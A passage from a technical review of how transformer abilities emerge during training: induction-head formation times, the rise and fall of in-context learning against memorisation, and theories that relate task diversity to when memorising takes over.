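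The slope for β comes from a slight bias in the buffers. While δ is zero, the buffer at each position is an average of everything up to that point. If B often follows A, the buffers at positions holding B contain slightly more A than average, because an A often came just before. Matching the current state A against these buffers puts slightly more attention on B, which is a good prediction. The effect at position j is only about 1/j, and summing it over the context gives the factor H_N.

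Both slopes push towards positive values, the direction of the induction head. The network therefore drifts off the plateau steadily, without needing a chance fluctuation, but so slowly that the loss hardly changes. Once β and δ are of order 1, the exponentials in the softmax dominate and the loss drops.

The waiting time follows from the speed of the faster parameter, β. It grows at a rate proportional to H_N/N, so the number of steps before the drop is of order

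$$\tau \sim \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

For a network that predicts only the state after the whole sequence, quadrupling the context from 256 to 1,024 states should thus make the wait about 3.2 times as long. If the network predicts every next state, as language models do, the estimate becomes 2N/(ln N)², and the same change should make the wait about 2.6 times as long.

Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by removing one of the slopes. After generating each sequence, they replaced its second-to-last state with a random draw, which destroys the tendency to return after two steps but barely affects the rest of the sequence. If the theory is right, β should still grow in proportion to training time t, but δ should now grow only through its link with β. Its growth rate would then be proportional to β, and therefore to t, so δ should grow as t². In the simulations, β grew as t with both kinds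 of sequence, while δ grew as t with the original sequences and as t² with the altered ones.

The N/ln N rule also held in a more standard two-layer transformer, though that model still lacked its first MLP block and was trained with a simple optimiser. Language models generally use more complex optimisers and position encodings, which introduce effects that the theory does not cover. The rule is therefore more useful as evidence for the mechanism than for predicting when the circuit will form in a real model.

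### A jump in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about softmax in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026). They studied only the copying step in the first layer, using a single attention layer that receives random tokens and has to output, at each position, the token before it. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the network's random starting weights and a certain number of training sequences, rather than following training over time.

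Attention can spread evenly over the whole context or focus on the previous token alone. With few training sequences, the even pattern is more probable. As the number grows, the difference shrinks, and beyond a critical point, near 300 sequences in the paper's main example, the previous-token pattern is more probable. Physicists call this a first-order transition, meaning that the system switches from one distinct state to another, as ice does when it melts, without passing through the states in between. For sequences of length N, the critical number of training sequences grows roughly as N(ln N)².

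When linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights, replaced softmax, the network began to use the context with less data. This transition was continuous (second-order), and the previous-token pattern then sharpened gradually. Networks trained in the ordinary way agreed with the theory for both types of attention. The abruptness therefore comes from the softmax and not just from the task.

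Lavie and colleagues conclude that under softmax attention, no observable sign precedes the transition as training data is added. This does not rule out warning signs within a single training run. In the theory of Gibson and colleagues, β and δ grow throughout the plateau, so someone who knew where to look could in principle track them. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which heads will form the circuit, and the early changes are tiny.

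### The same training, different outcomes

If steady slopes drive the transition, runs that differ only in their seed should go through it at about the same time, and in the simplest settings they do. When another solution competes, the timing can differ widely between seeds. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 seeds with a number of chains close to the point where memorising outcompetes the induction head. All but a few either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps.

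In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found such two-peaked results for several abilities. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly failed. One-layer models added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never succeeded on the longer ones, however wide the models were. Above a minimum size, the share of successful seeds rose gradually as model size increased. With only one run per size, this gradual rise can look like a sudden breakthrough if the run at one size fails and the run at the next succeeds.

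They also tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 10 per cent of the mix was exam questions, 80 resets of the model with 0.5 billion parameters produced two clusters. Models in one cluster scored near zero because they had not relearned to answer in the right format, while models in the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around the guessing level or above after all 80 resets. The split in the smaller model mainly reflects whether it relearned the answer format, rather than how well it knew the subjects.

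The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the test questions instead of using a pass-or-fail score, so pass-or-fail scoring alone does not explain them. The ordinary training loss of the same 80 runs, however, formed a single smooth peak.

Those results are about whether an ability is present at the end of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when an ability appears during training. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They counted an ability as present if the model's most likely next token on a test prompt was correct.

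In one task, the model was given a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at widely different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. A second task, identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, was harder, and most seeds at around the size of the smallest GPT-2 hadn't learned it by the end of training. On both tasks, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

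Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one before it to find out what had changed. They recorded every head's attention pattern as the later checkpoint processed the test prompt. They then inserted these patterns into the earlier checkpoint, one head at a time, and measured how much each raised the probability of the correct token. Inserting the 16 most helpful patterns together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The rest of the earlier network could evidently already use the information once attention delivered it.

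This is good evidence that the network lacked the right attention pattern, but two things weaken it. In a copying task, an attention pattern that points at the right token contains much of the answer, and the experimenters chose the 16 heads because they helped on that same prompt. A separate experiment strengthens the case. On an artificial task with a known correct pattern, longer contexts led to longer plateaus, and with the longest context the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Nudging the attention scores towards the correct pattern cut the plateau to about 100 steps, whatever the context length.

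### Forecasting a single run

Aoyama and colleagues seem to show the opposite of all this, namely that the timing is highly predictable. They trained language models on web text with different batch sizes B (sequences per update) and context lengths C, and found that induction heads start to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, and three seeds gave nearly the same times. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens.

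Repeated runs of whole models are consistent with this. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained most of the Pythia seeds that Baherwani and colleagues later used. They found that accuracy on simple benchmarks began to improve around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, at every model size. Only two of the 50 runs ended as clear outliers, and the loss had spiked in both.

The two sets of results measure different things. Aoyama and colleagues looked for the first head that matches and copies, a skill that almost every page of text gives practice in. When they generated text with adjustable statistics, induction heads formed only if words recurred often enough and, more importantly, if the same word tended to follow each time. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. They also found that the simplest repetition,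 completing a word that had occurred earlier, arrived early in small models. Timing varied widely for abilities that need several heads to cooperate or that require picking out one token in a long stretch. Different prompts for the same ability also reached the threshold at different times within one run, although they shared many of the same heads.

The effect of context length differs between settings, so a rule from one may not hold in another. A longer context increases the number of steps before the drop in the theory of Gibson and colleagues, but reduces it in the formula for web text. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer stretch of text makes the match harder to find but also supplies more tokens and more repeated pairs in every update, and that the second effect is stronger in ordinary text.

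For a less common ability, then, a single run gives little basis for predicting whether or when the ability will appear. The score stays flat until the jump, so extending the curve predicts no jump. At a given step, the score can be flat both in a run that is about to succeed and in one that won't succeed before training ends. Repeating the run with other seeds would give an estimate of the odds, but that is rarely affordable for a large model. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the computing cost.

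## How in-context learning and its replacement share and compete for circuits

The 2023 experiments with wider and narrower networks suggested that in-context learning (ICL) and its replacement compete for space in the network, but did not show where. To find out, several of the same researchers reproduced the rise and fall of ICL in a network small enough to analyze in detail, and published the results in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. "Coopetition", a term from game theory, means cooperating and competing at the same time.

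The network had two layers with eight attention heads each, a residual stream 64 numbers wide and no MLP blocks. It trained on 12,800 Omniglot characters, with 20 drawings and one fixed label per character. Each context held two labelled drawings, and one of them always showed the query's character.

The team used four evaluators. In the table, theta's usual label is 17 and lambda's is 24. The hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), chooses among the labels in the context, unlike pure in-weights learning (IWL).

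| Sequence | Context | Query | ICL | CIWL | Pure IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | θ 17, λ 24 | θ | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| ICL evaluator | θ 0, λ 1 | θ | 0 | a guess | 17 |
| IWL evaluator | α 0, λ 24 | θ | a guess | a guess | 17 |
| CIWL evaluator | α 17, λ 24 | θ | a guess | 17 | 17 |
| Flip evaluator | θ 24, λ 17 | θ | 24 | 17 | 17 |

A network that passes the CIWL evaluator but fails the IWL evaluator must be using the hybrid. The Flip evaluator measures which strategy influences the output more. It counts the context's label, 24, as correct, so a network that always follows the context scores 100 per cent and one that always follows its stored associations scores zero. Every evaluator except IWL compares only the outputs for the two labels in the context, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

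### A hybrid instead of pure memory

ICL emerged early and then faded. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network could do both ICL and CIWL. The Flip score rose above 50 per cent, then fell to zero as CIWL took over. By 20 million sequences, each character had been the query about 1,600 times. Different starting weights changed the timing but not the overall pattern.

At the end of training, the network scored 98.7 per cent on the CIWL evaluator but had learned almost no pure IWL. It could pick the right label from those in the context but almost never produce it when it wasn't there. Even in a run 16 times as long, it chose the right label out of 12,800 on only 0.08 per cent of the IWL sequences, compared with 0.008 per cent for guessing.

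The second-layer heads carry out the hybrid strategy. They attend from the query to its correct label, regardless of which drawing is next to that label, and copy the label to the output. Researchers call this pattern a skip-trigram because it links a label, a later query and the answer, skipping anything in between. To check the copying, the team switched off all but one second-layer head and set by hand how strongly it attended to the correct label. For every head, accuracy tracked the strength of this attention almost perfectly.

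Eight small attention heads have to store 12,800 associations, and they seem to do so jointly. On average, each head gives the correct label about 80 per cent of its attention, but the heads differ on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention made it more accurate when it worked alone, but often made the network worse when all the heads were active. The team regards this as preliminary evidence that the heads store the associations in overlapping form.

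In 2023, Singh and colleagues described the replacement as in-weights learning (IWL). The hybrid fits their results better, because their networks did poorly on the IWL evaluator but better when the right label was somewhere in the context.

However, the 2023 networks had MLP blocks, which the small network lacked. In the 2023 networks, penalising large weights in the MLP blocks alone made ICL fade less, while penalising only the attention weights did not help. Singh and colleagues concluded that the MLP blocks held much of the stored information. The small network still lost ICL, so the replacement doesn't need MLP blocks, though it may use them where they exist.

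When the 2025 team added MLP blocks to the small network, the main result stayed much the same, but pure IWL became much stronger when there were few characters and few drawings. With 12,800 characters and five drawings of each, ICL faded and later came back, so it is hard to say what such a network's final strategy would be.

Unlike a network that uses pure IWL, one that uses the hybrid, CIWL, depends heavily on its context, so removing the context ruins its answers. A test that only checks whether the context affects the output could therefore give a positive result for ICL after ICL has disappeared.

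### One second layer for both strategies

A one-layer network learned CIWL just as well, so the two-layer solution looks needlessly complicated. In the two-layer network, the second layer relied heavily on the first. Cutting the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys reduced accuracy on the CIWL evaluator from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent. Cutting its contribution to the values reduced accuracy to 59.3 per cent, and cutting its contribution to the queries reduced it only to 95.4 per cent. Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which indicates that the first layer did not supply the answer itself.

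An induction head also depends on the first layer for information about what came before each label. The team therefore suspected that CIWL used the same circuit, and tested this by swapping weights between checkpoints of a single run.

Researchers took the second layer and the output layer from the end of training, when the network used CIWL, and put them into every earlier checkpoint. Checkpoints from after the initial flat stretch of training behaved much as they had before the swap. Those from the period of strong ICL still did ICL, although their second layer now came from a network that no longer did. In the opposite test, they combined the first layer from one checkpoint with the second layer from each later checkpoint. The network kept behaving as it had at the checkpoint that supplied the first layer. The switch from ICL to CIWL must therefore happen in the first layer.

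At the positions that hold labels, first-layer heads had stopped attending to the previous token and started attending to their own position. The Flip sequence θ 24, λ 17, θ shows how this could reverse the answer:

| | First layer attends to the previous token | First layer attends to its own position |
|---|---|---|
| Information at label 24 | the drawing of θ beside it | a stored pattern for 24, resembling λ |
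| Information at label 17 | the drawing of λ beside it | a stored pattern for 17, resembling θ |
| Label that matches the query θ | 24 | 17 |

In both columns, the second layer matches the query to the label whose information resembles it and copies that label. The stored patterns are a conjecture. The team believes the first layer learns to turn each label into something like a typical drawing of its character, but could not verify this directly.

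In-context learning and its replacement compete for attention at the label positions. Each head's attention weights add up to 1, and nearly all of the weight at these positions goes either to the previous token or to the label itself, so more attention to one means less for the other.

### How the replacement helps in-context learning to form

It is odd that ICL appears at all if training ends in CIWL. Removing the alternative to ICL did not make it easier to learn. When the labels were reassigned in every training sequence, which made stored associations useless, the network got stuck at a loss of ln 2 (0.69 nats), the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context. But when the second layer and output layer were taken from the end of the standard run and held fixed, the network learned ICL quickly.

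Earlier work explains why this helps. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a similar network on reassigned labels, with only 50 drawings and five labels. They fixed parts of the computation in their finished form from the start of training and watched how the network learned the rest. This separated the circuit into three parts:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
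- matching the query
- copying the label to the output

When the network had only label copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start. Learning only matching gave a nearly smooth curve. The long plateau and sudden drop appeared when the network had to learn all three parts together.

Matching took longer to learn with more characters, and copying took longer to learn with more labels. With 12,800 of each, an induction circuit has a lot to learn before any part of it is very useful. CIWL also needs matching and copying, so training on the ordinary data can build these parts even before ICL works.

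The second layer in the 2025 test came from a run that had gone through a period of ICL, which might have shaped it. The team therefore trained another network only on CIWL-evaluator sequences, which ICL cannot solve. They took its second layer and output layer at various points in training and held them fixed in networks learning from reassigned labels. ICL formed only when the weights came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. The later weights had probably become too specialised.

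CIWL can also prevent ICL from appearing. When the CIWL-only network was switched to the ordinary training data early on, ICL appeared and then faded. When it was switched later, after CIWL had fully formed, ICL never appeared.

CIWL helps ICL emerge more than ICL helps CIWL. In another run, the team prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. ICL never emerged, but CIWL developed almost as usual, so CIWL does not require ICL to emerge first. ICL also did not depend on a lucky set of starting weights. When the team repeated the main run from the same starting weights but switched off the three first-layer heads that had supported ICL, ICL emerged only slightly later.

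ICL thus appears in this network because it lowers the loss, uses parts that CIWL also needs, and forms faster than thousands of stored associations. Results with smaller data sets support this account. With 1,600 characters, ICL never became the dominant strategy, and when there were also only five drawings of each character, it didn't emerge at all. CIWL presumably forms too quickly when there is less to store.

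It is less clear how much ICL needs this help in larger networks. The two-layer network developed ICL only with learned position vectors, not with two other common position encodings, whereas larger networks depend less on the choice of encoding. The 12-layer networks of Kapl and colleagues also learned to handle reassigned labels within a million steps without any supplied weights. CIWL may therefore help ICL in small networks but matter much less in larger ones.

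### A model with four vectors

The team condensed these interactions into a small mathematical model. Gradient descent adjusts four vectors, a, b, c and d, to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu_1\right)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

Stars mark the target values. The vector a stands for the first-layer attention that ICL needs, d for the first-layer attention that CIWL needs, and b and c for the second layer that they share. The product a ⊗ b ⊗ c is a table of all the numbers aᵢbⱼcₖ, so learning any one vector helps little while the others are wrong.

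The first squared distance is the error of ICL and the second is the error of CIWL. The model multiplies them because either strategy can solve the training task, so once one error is near zero, the other hardly affects the loss. The constant μ₁ represents a small, permanent disadvantage of ICL. The last term, with strength α, penalises the network for having a and d at the same time.

In the simulations, a, b and c each had 20 entries and d had 160, which made d slower to learn. Both μ₁ and α were 0.1. Suppose each error is 1 when the network has learned nothing of that strategy and 0 when it has learned it fully, and suppose the overlap term is 1 when both a and d are complete. The loss then takes these values:

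| State | ICL error | CIWL error | Overlap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| ICL only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a plateau, a, b and c reach their correct values together and the loss drops to about 0.1. CIWL now lacks only d, because b and c are already correct. But d grows slowly, because its slope is multiplied by the first bracket, which is now only about 0.1. As d grows, the overlap term pushes a down, and the shrinking CIWL error weakens the slope that holds a up. Eventually a returns to zero and the ICL error rises back to its starting level, while the total loss continues to fall.

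If μ₁ is zero, ICL alone can bring the loss to zero. In those simulations, ICL formed first and stayed, and d shrank to zero.

In the model, the error of CIWL also rose briefly just as ICL was forming, which the team had not planned. When they went back to the real network, they found a similar bump in its loss on the CIWL evaluator. This match supports the model, but most of the model's behaviour follows from assumptions that the team put in. The model shows that shared parts, competition and a small lasting disadvantage are enough to make ICL rise and fall, but it can't explain where the disadvantage comes from.

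### Matching a drawing and matching a label

In 2023, Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning fades because softmax attention is imprecise. That cannot be the whole explanation if CIWL replaces in-context learning, because CIWL also uses softmax attention and its heads put only about 80 per cent of their attention on the correct label.

ICL has to compare the query with another drawing of the same character, usually by a different person, that changes from sequence to sequence, whereas CIWL compares the query with a label that is the same every time. Comparing two drawings is probably less reliable, which would give ICL a slightly higher loss even when it picks the right answer.

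The team tested this by making the matching drawing in the context an exact copy of the query, which makes matching easier without making memorising easier. In the small network, ICL then emerged and stayed, and the Flip score approached 100 per cent.

They then repeated the test with the 12-layer networks and eight-pair contexts from 2023, using exact copies for all three matching drawings. ICL again showed no sign of declining. But these networks lose ICL so slowly without exact copies that the comparison run had not completely lost it either. This result is therefore weaker evidence that ICL would last indefinitely.

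Bratulić and colleagues found that exact copies reduced the fading but did not entirely prevent it. One reason may be that a tenth of their training sequences were not bursty, so the context in those sequences seldom contained a match. Stored associations remain useful for such sequences no matter how good ICL becomes.

Training on exact copies may also produce a narrower ability, because a network that only has to find an identical image can succeed without learning that thetas drawn by two people are the same character.

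### When stored associations come first

Pure IWL can also appear first and delay ICL. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case in a two-layer network with one attention head per layer.

Each sequence in their task consists of pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one of those pairs, and the network has to supply the second. Common tokens have a usual partner, which the network can memorise, but they can also appear with an unusual one. Rare tokens keep receiving new random vectors, so the network can find their partners only in the context.

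All the common pairs play the same role in the data, so exchanging one pair for another changes nothing on average. Musat and colleagues used this symmetry, and a similar one for positions, to prove that the weights stay within a small set of directions if they start there. A direction here is a particular pattern of change across many weights. Their network has 28 such directions for its attention and output weights, and only four grew noticeably in training:

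- α makes the first layer attend to the previous token.
- β matches the query with what the first layer copied.
- γ sends the token that the second layer retrieved to the output.
- δ links a token directly to its usual partner.

α, β and γ form an induction head, and δ is pure IWL. When Musat and colleagues removed everything except α, β and γ, the network scored 75 per cent on the ICL test, compared with 77 per cent for the full network. Removing any one of the three as well reduced the score to 5 per cent or less. With δ alone, the network scored 99 per cent on the IWL test, compared with 22 per cent for the full network. The induction head evidently interferes with the stored links when the context doesn't contain the right pair.

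In training, δ grew first. Once it handles the usual pairs, those pairs no longer give the induction head any errors to correct. The gradient that drives ICL then shrinks to

$$\nabla_{\text{ICL}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{with IWL}} \approx \bigl(f_r + (1-f_r)f_v\bigr)\,\nabla_{\text{ICL}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{without IWL}}$$

where fᵣ is the share of queries that are rare tokens and fᵥ is the share of common queries with an unusual partner. If 10 per cent of queries are rare and 20 per cent of the common ones have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so ICL receives little more than a quarter of the gradient it would otherwise have. A second result concerns burstiness. In a long context, repeating the relevant pair b times multiplies the gradient for ICL by about b. Both results agree with the experiments of 2022, in which rare characters, changing labels and bursty sequences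 all favoured ICL.

In the standard Omniglot task, every character keeps its usual label and the network can eventually memorise them all. If the same reasoning applies there, both shares are zero, and once the network has memorised the labels, no gradient remains to maintain ICL. The four-vector model has the same property by construction, because it multiplies the two errors. Musat and colleagues derived the property from the cross-entropy loss of a simplified transformer.

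The two experiments can show opposite orders of events because their networks had different amounts to memorize. One experiment had 16 common tokens, each with a single fixed vector, and one direction stored all the pairs at once. The Omniglot network had to store 12,800 characters, with 20 drawings of each, which gave in-context learning time to form first.

The analysis explains why ICL can appear late better than it explains why ICL fades. A missing gradient stops an ability from improving but doesn't remove it. In the Omniglot network, competition for first-layer attention removes ICL, but the links stored in δ bypass attention and so don't compete for it. The analysis's experiment also ran for only 250 training steps, and 90 per cent of its tokens were rare, so ICL was still needed.

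Induction heads can also compete with each other. In a three-layer network with one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3, and the starting weights determined which one formed. The first two circuits share the same previous-token head, and the outcome shifted gradually from one to the other as the starting weights changed. The shift to the third circuit was abrupt because that circuit uses layer 2 for a different function. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 formed only when a weight belonging to the third circuit also started large. Musat and colleagues suggest that the third circuit held back the one in layers 1 and 3, which allowed the one in layers 1 and 2 to form.

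## How the number of training tasks sets when memorising takes over

In the Omniglot experiments, in-context learning (ICL) faded more slowly when the network had more characters to memorise. Several groups have since studied how the number of things to memorise affects when memorising takes over. They mostly use problems simple enough that they can work out what a perfect memoriser and a perfect generaliser would predict, then check which one a trained network resembles.

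### Two solutions to a regression problem

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers sequences with up to 16 examples of a linear rule. Each example consists of a list x of eight random numbers and a target

$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise with variance σ². The eight weights in w define the task. The transformer has to predict each target from the examples before it. Every sequence has new inputs and new noise, but its w always comes from a fixed pool of M tasks, which the team drew at random before training. M is the task diversity. The training loss is the mean squared error, which for normally distributed noise is the same as cross-entropy apart from constants.

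The memorising solution assumes that w is one of the M training tasks. After k examples, it estimates the weights as

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = p_1 w_1 + \dots + p_M w_M, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-E_1/2\sigma^2} + \dots + e^{-E_M/2\sigma^2}}$$

where Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task i makes on those k examples. The estimate is an average of the training tasks in which a task counts for more the better it fits the examples. After a few examples, one task usually has nearly all the weight.

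The generalising solution assumes that w could be any set of weights from the normal distribution that produced the pool. Its estimate is

$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = \left(X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the list of their targets and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It finds the weights that fit the examples best, with a slight pull towards zero that matters only when there are few examples. The training tasks do not appear in the formula, so it works equally well on new ones.

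For example, suppose the pool holds only two tasks, each defined by a single weight. The weights are 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25.

| True weight | Examples | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in the pool) | one, with x = 1 and y = 3 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 2.2 (not in the pool) | ten, each with x = 1 and y = 2.2 | 3.00 | 2.15 |

The memorising solution needs only one example to recognise a familiar task, but it cannot learn an unfamiliar task from any number of examples. The memorising and generalising solutions both use the context, unlike pure in-weights learning. A network that moves from generalising to memorising loses the ability to learn a new task from the examples.

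For any finite pool of training tasks, memorising gives the lowest possible training loss. If training always found the lowest loss, every network trained on such a pool would end up memorising.

### Small pools and large pools

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps on task pools of different sizes. With up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the memorising solution, performing as well as possible on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. With larger pools, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising solution, while its training loss stayed above the minimum.

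To find out whether these networks needed more training, the team doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per step. When the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data from the same tasks moved the networks towards memorising. Above the threshold, it moved them closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of steps instead gave the same threshold. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute that the threshold is permanent.

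Above the threshold, the transformer did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the memorising solution, which suggests that it was not just memorising imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues made the blurred version by replacing each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and they chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks.

In a smaller, four-layer model trained on up to about 1,000 tasks, predictions on new tasks first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. The training time before they were closest grew in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks increased it by about 39 per cent. With more than about 1,000 tasks, the predictions were still approaching ridge regression after two million steps.

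The threshold also depends on the network and on how it is trained. It was only between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for the small model, and making that model wider or deeper raised it. Widening the large model made no difference. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but also made the model less accurate.

### A contest between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the timing by treating training as a choice between the two solutions. They ask how strongly an ideal statistician would favour each one after seeing the training data. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of memorising against generalising are

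$$\ln\frac{P(\text{mem}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{gen}\mid\text{data})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{mem})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{gen})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{mem})}{P(\text{gen})}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the data. The log probability of the data under a solution is minus the number of observations times the solution's average loss, so the evidence is the number of observations times ΔL, the generalising solution's average loss minus the memorising solution's.

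Neural networks learn less from their data than an ideal statistician would. To allow for this, Wurgaft and colleagues use the common finding that the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks as a power of training time, n^−α after n steps. Summing n^−α over N steps gives a total that grows as N^(1−α), which they multiply by a constant γ to get the effective number of observations.

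The second term is the preference before any data arrive. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks favour simple solutions, and that the prior probability of a solution is proportional to 2 to the power −K^β. Here K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries it out, and β adjusts how heavily the network penalises complexity. Putting the two terms together gives

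$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}, \qquad \Delta K^{\beta} = \ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

where η is the log odds. The network's prediction is then a mixture of the two solutions. The memorising one has weight 1/(1 + e^−η) and the generalising one has the rest.

Early in training, N is small, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the lower loss of the memorising solution counts for more. The two are level when η is zero, which happens at

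$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2. Suppose the complexity term ΔK^β is 50 and γΔL is 0.5. Memorising then takes over after (50/0.5)² = 10,000 steps. If the complexity term doubles to 100, the crossover moves to 40,000 steps. If ΔL also halves, it moves to 160,000.

The change is quick. In the first of these cases, the memorising solution's share of the weight rises from 7 per cent after 9,000 steps to 92 per cent after 11,000.

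Adding tasks to the pool affects both terms. A memorising program has to contain a table of all the tasks, so its complexity grows with the pool, while the generalising program's complexity stays the same. A larger pool also covers the possible tasks more densely, so the two solutions make more similar predictions and ΔL shrinks. Both effects delay the crossover, and together they make N* grow faster than the number of tasks.

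If ΔL were zero, the crossover would never happen. This is consistent with the Omniglot runs in which exact copies of the query made ICL persist.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, two-label classification, and predicting draws from urns. In the urn setting, each task is an urn with a fixed mixture of coloured balls, and the network sees a series of draws and predicts the next. The generalising solution counts how often each colour has come up and adds one to every count. The memorising solution works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from.

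Competition between circuits for first-layer attention removed ICL in the small Omniglot network, but it can't explain the shift to memorising in the urn task. A one-layer network does that task without forming an induction head, yet it too generalised first and then memorised.

The team measured complexity by compressing the Python code for each solution, together with any stored tables, and taking the smallest result from four compression programs. They then fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions separately for each of 72 combinations of task type, context length and other settings. Each combination covered 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. The fit used 80 per cent of the pairs of training time and number of tasks and left the rest for testing.

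In regression, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions (an R² of 0.97). The average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. High scores are partly expected, because the two solutions often make similar predictions. Better evidence is that measurements of how close each network was to one solution or the other had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the formula's mixture weights, although these measurements were not used in the fit.

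The formula does not cover the start of training. When N is near zero, it predicts that an untrained network generalises perfectly, so Wurgaft and colleagues applied it only once a network's predictions were close to some mixture of the two solutions. It also covers only predictions on sequences from the training tasks. They leave new tasks, where the loss of ICL shows most clearly, to later work.

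The complexity measure is weaker than the rest because a short Python program may not be easy for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification settings, networks with few items to learn memorised them even though the memorising and generalising programs compressed to about the same size. The team corrected for this by multiplying the generalising program's size by five.

Many networks also stopped short of full memorisation, although the formula predicts that they reach it. Lowering the learning rate (the size of the weight changes) during training brought them closer, but the effect was sensitive to the training setup. In one regression experiment, it worked when training began with 500 steps of gradually rising learning rate but failed with 5,000. With the lowered rate, the team could test crossover times for pools of up to 512 urns, in runs of up to 10 million steps. The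 times did grow faster than the number of urns, though the last two crossovers did not match the formula well because memorising had slowed down.

Given these limits, the fit is good evidence that two solutions with a gradually shifting balance describe the networks' behaviour. It is weaker evidence that complexity holds memorising back, because β is a free parameter that adjusts the penalty in every setting. For example, in networks with wider MLP blocks, memorising took over even with larger pools, and the fitted β was lower.

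### The same trade-off from another theory

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reach a similar trade-off by a different route. They start from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same output. For a Bayesian learner with n samples, the theory gives each solution a cost of approximately

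$$F = n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

and the learner prefers the solution with the lower cost. Here ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ is its local learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of weights that matter for it. A solution has a low λ if many of its weights can change without raising the loss.

The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as ln n, so a simple solution can win at first and a more accurate one later. The switch comes when

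$$\frac{n}{\ln n} > \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

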